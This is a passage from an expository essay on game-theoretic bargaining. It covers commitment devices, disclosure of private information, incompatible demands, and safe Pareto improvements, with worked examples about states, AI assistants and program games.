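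But the theorem does not imply this assumption, because it also allows wasteful equilibria. In the dispute involving the state with a weak point, suppose each state submits a device that ignores the other's. State 1's device makes the risky offer of 0.2. State 2's device keeps inspectors out and rejects any offer worth less than fighting. Neither state gains if it alone switches to a conditional device, because the other's device would not respond to the change. A strong state 2 therefore rejects the offer and fights, although both states could have disclosed and committed.

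Clifton and colleagues recognise this possibility elsewhere in their essay. Their list of causes of conflict has separate entries for playing an inefficient equilibrium and for miscoordination, in which the agents aim at different efficient equilibria. They also drop Fearon's assumption and require only that each agent do the best it can given its beliefs. Their claim about infeasibility is consistent with this list if it covers only conflicts caused by private information alone. An observer who sees two agents keeping their secrets cannot conclude from this claim that they were unable to share them.

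### Which agreement?

Agents may also agree that some deal is better than war but disagree about which deal to sign. Suppose state 1 believes there is a 0.4 chance that its opponent is strong, instead of 0.6. The table compares what each side can expect.

| | Strong state 2 | Weak state 2 | State 1, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, state 1 offers 0.2 | 0.60 (war) | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Share equal to state 2's chance of winning | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
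| Smaller share | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Certain war | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

State 1 would refuse an agreement that gives state 2 a share equal to its chance of winning, but it would sign the one with the smaller share. That agreement also leaves both types of state 2 better off than no agreement. More generally, if state 2 gets x more than it would from fighting, state 1 expects 0.64 − x. State 1 signs if x is at most 0.08, the average value that war destroys when there is no agreement.

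State 2 can demand more by binding itself to fight unless state 1 signs. State 1's only alternative to the agreement is then war, so it would accept any x up to 0.2. But state 1 can also bind itself to reject any agreement with x above 0.01. The devices that let the states enforce a deal also let each of them hold out for a better one. The theorem allows every value of x from 0 to 0.2 and doesn't determine which the states will choose. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) calls this kind of choice "an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem".

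### Incompatible commitments

If both states hold out for a larger share, they may end up with no deal. Compared with certain war, peace saves a total of 0.2, which the two states can divide. Suppose each state can commit to a hard demand for 0.15 or a soft demand for 0.05. If both make hard demands, they go to war. If only one does, it gets 0.15 and the other gets 0.05. If both make soft demands, they get 0.1 each.

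A state that thinks its rival will make a hard demand with probability h expects 0.15(1 − h) from a hard demand and 0.05h + 0.1(1 − h) from a soft one. The hard demand is better if h is below one half. If each state thinks the other will probably be soft, both make hard demands and war is certain. Without commitments, they would have fought only if state 2 was strong, a 40% chance. If each correctly believes that the other makes a hard demand half the time, they fight 25% of the time. Commitment can therefore make war more or less likely, depending on how well the states predict each other.

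Agents that can read each other's code still face this danger. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants arrange a meeting. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, and slot 2 reverses these payoffs. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and both get nothing if the assistants fail to agree.

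Suppose the first person thinks the second's program will probably insist on slot 2 but give way to a program that always demands slot 1. The first person then submits a program that always demands slot 1. This is the best choice if the other program will either give way or always demand slot 2, and the chance that it gives way is above one third. The second person reasons the same way and submits a program that always demands slot 2. Neither program yields, so the two people never meet. The programs can read each other perfectly, but their owners had to choose them before seeing each other's choice.

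In a research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar danger for powerful AIs. Two AIs could each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either could verify what the other had done. They might try to avoid conflict by promising to back down if their demands turned out to be incompatible. But an AI that made this promise would give its rival a reason to demand more, so it might prefer a commitment it could not revoke.

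### Contracts that recognise only exact copies

Two sides that want the same agreement can still fail to reach it if their devices do not recognise each other. In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2009) find the same kind of circularity in tax law as in the retailers' promises to undercut each other. Pennsylvania exempts residents of another state from its income tax if that state has a "reciprocal" agreement, so each state's law depends on the other's.

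Peters and Szentes let players sign any contract that a formal language can express. They object that simply adding a "reciprocal contract" to the list of allowed contracts would build the desired result into the assumptions. In their model, each contract has a code number, and contracts can depend on each other's numbers. They show that the language already contains a contract that can refer to its own number. In the prisoner's dilemma, this contract cooperates only with a contract that has the same number, so it is as sensitive to wording as Tennenholtz's program.

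DiGiovanni and Clifton's simulation-based program avoids this problem but still checks for one particular agreement. If one program were written to give a strong state 2 a share of 0.65 and the other a share of 0.70, they would punish each other.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that conditional commitments may be incompatible in practice, and that agents may find it impractical to reveal their strategies or source code. *Definable and contractible contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) finds that when players have private information, even contracts that recognise each other generally support fewer outcomes than a central designer could.

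### What a proposal reveals

So far, we have not said who proposes the terms. If state 2 does, its choice of terms may reveal its type before state 1 has committed to anything.

Suppose again that the chance of a strong state 2 is 0.4, and that state 2 can propose one of two agreements. The "steep" agreement gives it 0.70 if it is strong and 0.22 if it is weak. The "flat" agreement gives it 0.65 or 0.25. State 1 expects about 0.59 from either, compared with 0.56 from gambling, so it would sign either one if it learned nothing about state 2 from the proposal.

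A strong state 2 prefers the steep agreement and a weak one prefers the flat one. But if each type proposed the agreement it preferred, state 1 could tell them apart. It would refuse either agreement and instead offer 0.6 to a strong state or 0.2 to a weak one, which each would accept. A weak state would then want to propose the steep agreement to be offered 0.6, so this can't be an equilibrium.

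Both types can instead make the same proposal and let the inspection determine state 2's share. In a separate 1983 paper, Myerson showed that an informed proposer loses nothing in general by doing this. Any outcome the types could reach with different proposals is also available if they all propose the same arrangement and reveal their information within it. DiGiovanni and Clifton's equilibrium works the same way. But the types still disagree about which agreement to propose, and this example has one equilibrium in which both propose the steep agreement and another in which both propose the flat one.

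Refusing an agreement can also reveal information. Celik and Peters (2011), in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism*, study players who return to the original game if one of them refuses an agreement. The refusal changes what the others believe about the player who refused, and so how they play. In one of their examples, some outcomes are possible only through an agreement that players will sometimes reject. Refusal may therefore be part of the equilibrium, even if everyone could have carried out the agreement.

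Balzer and Schneider (2023) propose a way to prevent such refusals. Each party gives its information to a device that keeps it secret at first but releases a garbled version to the others if someone refuses to take part. This threat is enough to make every type accept the best arrangement.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices fix the punishment in advance, so what a refusal reveals makes no difference to how the others respond.

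### The cost of becoming transparent

Some agents could make themselves transparent but would lose too much by doing so. Clifton and colleagues suggested that an early AGI might fall behind its rivals while it built a successor that others could inspect. Such an AGI would be able to make itself transparent but choose not to, so calling this infeasible is not quite accurate.

Suppose state 2 would lose 0.06 by making itself transparent, for instance because it would be exposed to attack while it prepared. It would then refuse an agreement that gave it only 0.05 more than fighting. The agreement saves the two states 0.08 on average, so both could still gain if state 1 offered a little more. If state 1 offered 0.07 more than fighting, it would keep 0.57 and state 2's net gain would be 0.01.

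State 1 would have to commit to these terms before state 2 started preparing. Otherwise, once state 2 had prepared, state 1 could cut the extra share to almost nothing, and state 2 would still have reason to sign. Inventors face the same hold-up problem, but here it arises before the states have the technology that is supposed to solve it.

### Better commitment and more threats

Clifton and colleagues warn that small improvements in agents' ability to commit could make conflict worse, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would prevent it. When commitments are more credible, threats are more profitable, so agents may make more threats and end up carrying some out.

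For example, suppose a criminal demands $10,000 from each target and threatens to do $30,000 of damage. Carrying out the threat costs the criminal $5,000. Three in ten targets never pay, and the rest pay if the damage they expect is greater than the demand. The criminal can't tell the two kinds of target apart.

| Chance that the criminal carries out a threat after a refusal | Who pays | Average loss from threats carried out, per target |
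|---|---|---|
| 30% | Nobody, so the criminal makes no threats | $0 |
| 40% | 70% of targets | $4,200 |
| 100% | 70% of targets | $10,500 |

If the criminal has a 30% chance of carrying out the threat, a target that refuses expects to lose only $9,000, so it doesn't pay. At 40%, the expected loss rises to $12,000, and making threats becomes profitable. The more credible threat then increases the damage, because some targets still refuse. If those targets could prove that they would never pay, the criminal would have no reason to threaten them and the damage would fall to zero. Making agents better able to commit can therefore be harmful if they don't also become better able to disclose private information.

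The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. Clifton and colleagues cite only unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk in support of their warning.

### Fallback agreements

Agents could prepare for incompatible demands by agreeing in advance on what to do if they arise. Clifton and colleagues suggest a series of conditional commitments, in which agents whose demands conflict at one level move to another bargaining process at the next. For instance, two AIs that each demanded 60% might fall back on a coin toss. But the agents could also disagree about the fallback, and a fallback that was too generous would give them less reason to moderate their original demands.

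In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for fallbacks that avoid this second difficulty. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. In their main example, two countries want a desert that contains oil. Each country's parliament lets a commission decide whether to demand the desert or hold back. If both commissions demand it, the countries fight and each gets −3. If only one does, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each country gets 1.

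The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to send only a political leader, without an army, and to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war. The commissions face the same choices and rewards as before, so they should behave the same way. The only difference is that if both demand the desert, there is no war and each country actually gets 1. If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

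Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country without an army would lose 5 to a country that had sent one. The commissions must also keep treating conflicting demands as though they would lead to war. If the commissions acted on the real payoffs, they would have much less reason to hold back.

The lottery that Clifton and colleagues attached to disclosure has a similar purpose. It replaces a war with a random draw that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AIs could also simulate a war and accept the result.

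When there are several safe improvements, the two sides may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that this brings back part of the original bargaining problem. They suggest that a player can still benefit by accepting whichever safe improvement the other demands, since even the less attractive ones often remove the worst outcome. Their later paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), applies similar reasoning to someone who chooses a game for other agents but can't predict which equilibrium they will reach.

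### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the idea to programs that read each other. A renegotiation program makes the same demands as before but also proposes what to do if the demands conflict. If the other program makes the same proposal, both follow it. In the meeting example, the programs could keep demanding slots 1 and 2 but fall back on slot 3, which gives each person a payoff of 1 instead of nothing.

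Two programs might still propose different fallbacks. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. A fixed rule then picks an outcome that is in both sets. They prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, players do no worse by using programs that guarantee each player at least the payoff from that player's least favourable efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this payoff is 1. A fallback at this level gives a rival no more than it would get by conceding completely, so the rival has no reason to provoke a conflict to reach it.

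This guarantee helps most when conflict would be worse than complete surrender. In the territory dispute, a state that surrendered everything would get 0, while even a weak state 2 expects 0.2 from war, so the guarantee doesn't rule out that war. The guarantee would help in an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, in which a failed negotiation leads one side to set off a doomsday device. The two sides could agree to fight without the device if their demands conflicted.

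The proof also assumes that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center, where all three authors worked, has since identified several reasons to doubt this. An agent might bargain harder against anyone it knows has a fallback. One of the programs in the 2024 paper also offers its fallback too freely, so a rival has little to lose by making harsher demands. The Center thinks making the offer conditional would probably fix this but has not confirmed it formally.

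The possibility that a rival will accept a fallback can also raise an AI's demand, even if the rival then refuses. For example, an AI might demand 60% whether or not its rival accepts the fallback, but it might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the rival would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs to rule out this effect before others will accept a fallback from it.

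Private information adds another difficulty. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume the players know each other's payoffs, and leave open whether a player who moves first would reveal private information by choosing to renegotiate. For example, a strong state might worry that proposing a fallback would make it look weak.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Most of these proposals require agents to show how they make decisions, which people and governments can seldom do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for safe improvements that rely only on promises that others can see being kept or broken. In their example, two countries dispute part of a newly navigable seaway, and each can claim it by sending its navy or by making an announcement. They first promise to let the result of a "token game" determine what they do in the real dispute. They then play the game by writing their choices on paper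 and revealing them at the same time.

| What the countries choose | Payoffs in the original dispute | Average payoffs after the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the announcement | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| Only one chooses the navy | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both choose the navy | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

Each payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2. The countries therefore face the same strategic choice as before, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume they will choose the same way. No outcome is worse for either country than in the original game, and most are better.

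The countries achieve these payoffs with lotteries over real outcomes. If one country controls the whole seaway, its payoff is 8 and the other country's is −1. If only one country chooses the navy on paper, a lottery gives that country the whole seaway two thirds of the time and gives the other country the whole seaway the rest of the time. The country that chose the navy gets 5 on average, and the other gets 2.

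The token game can help even if both countries are confident of getting 5 in the original dispute. No single agreement could satisfy them both, since the most they can each get on average is 3.5. But each can accept the token game without giving up its hope of winning.

If both choose the navy on paper, they still go to war half the time. A milder result would make them more willing to choose the navy, and they might no longer play the token game as they would have played the original. Both countries also know all the payoffs in this example. If one were unsure of the other's strength, it might not be able to tell whether a proposed token game was safe for both of them.
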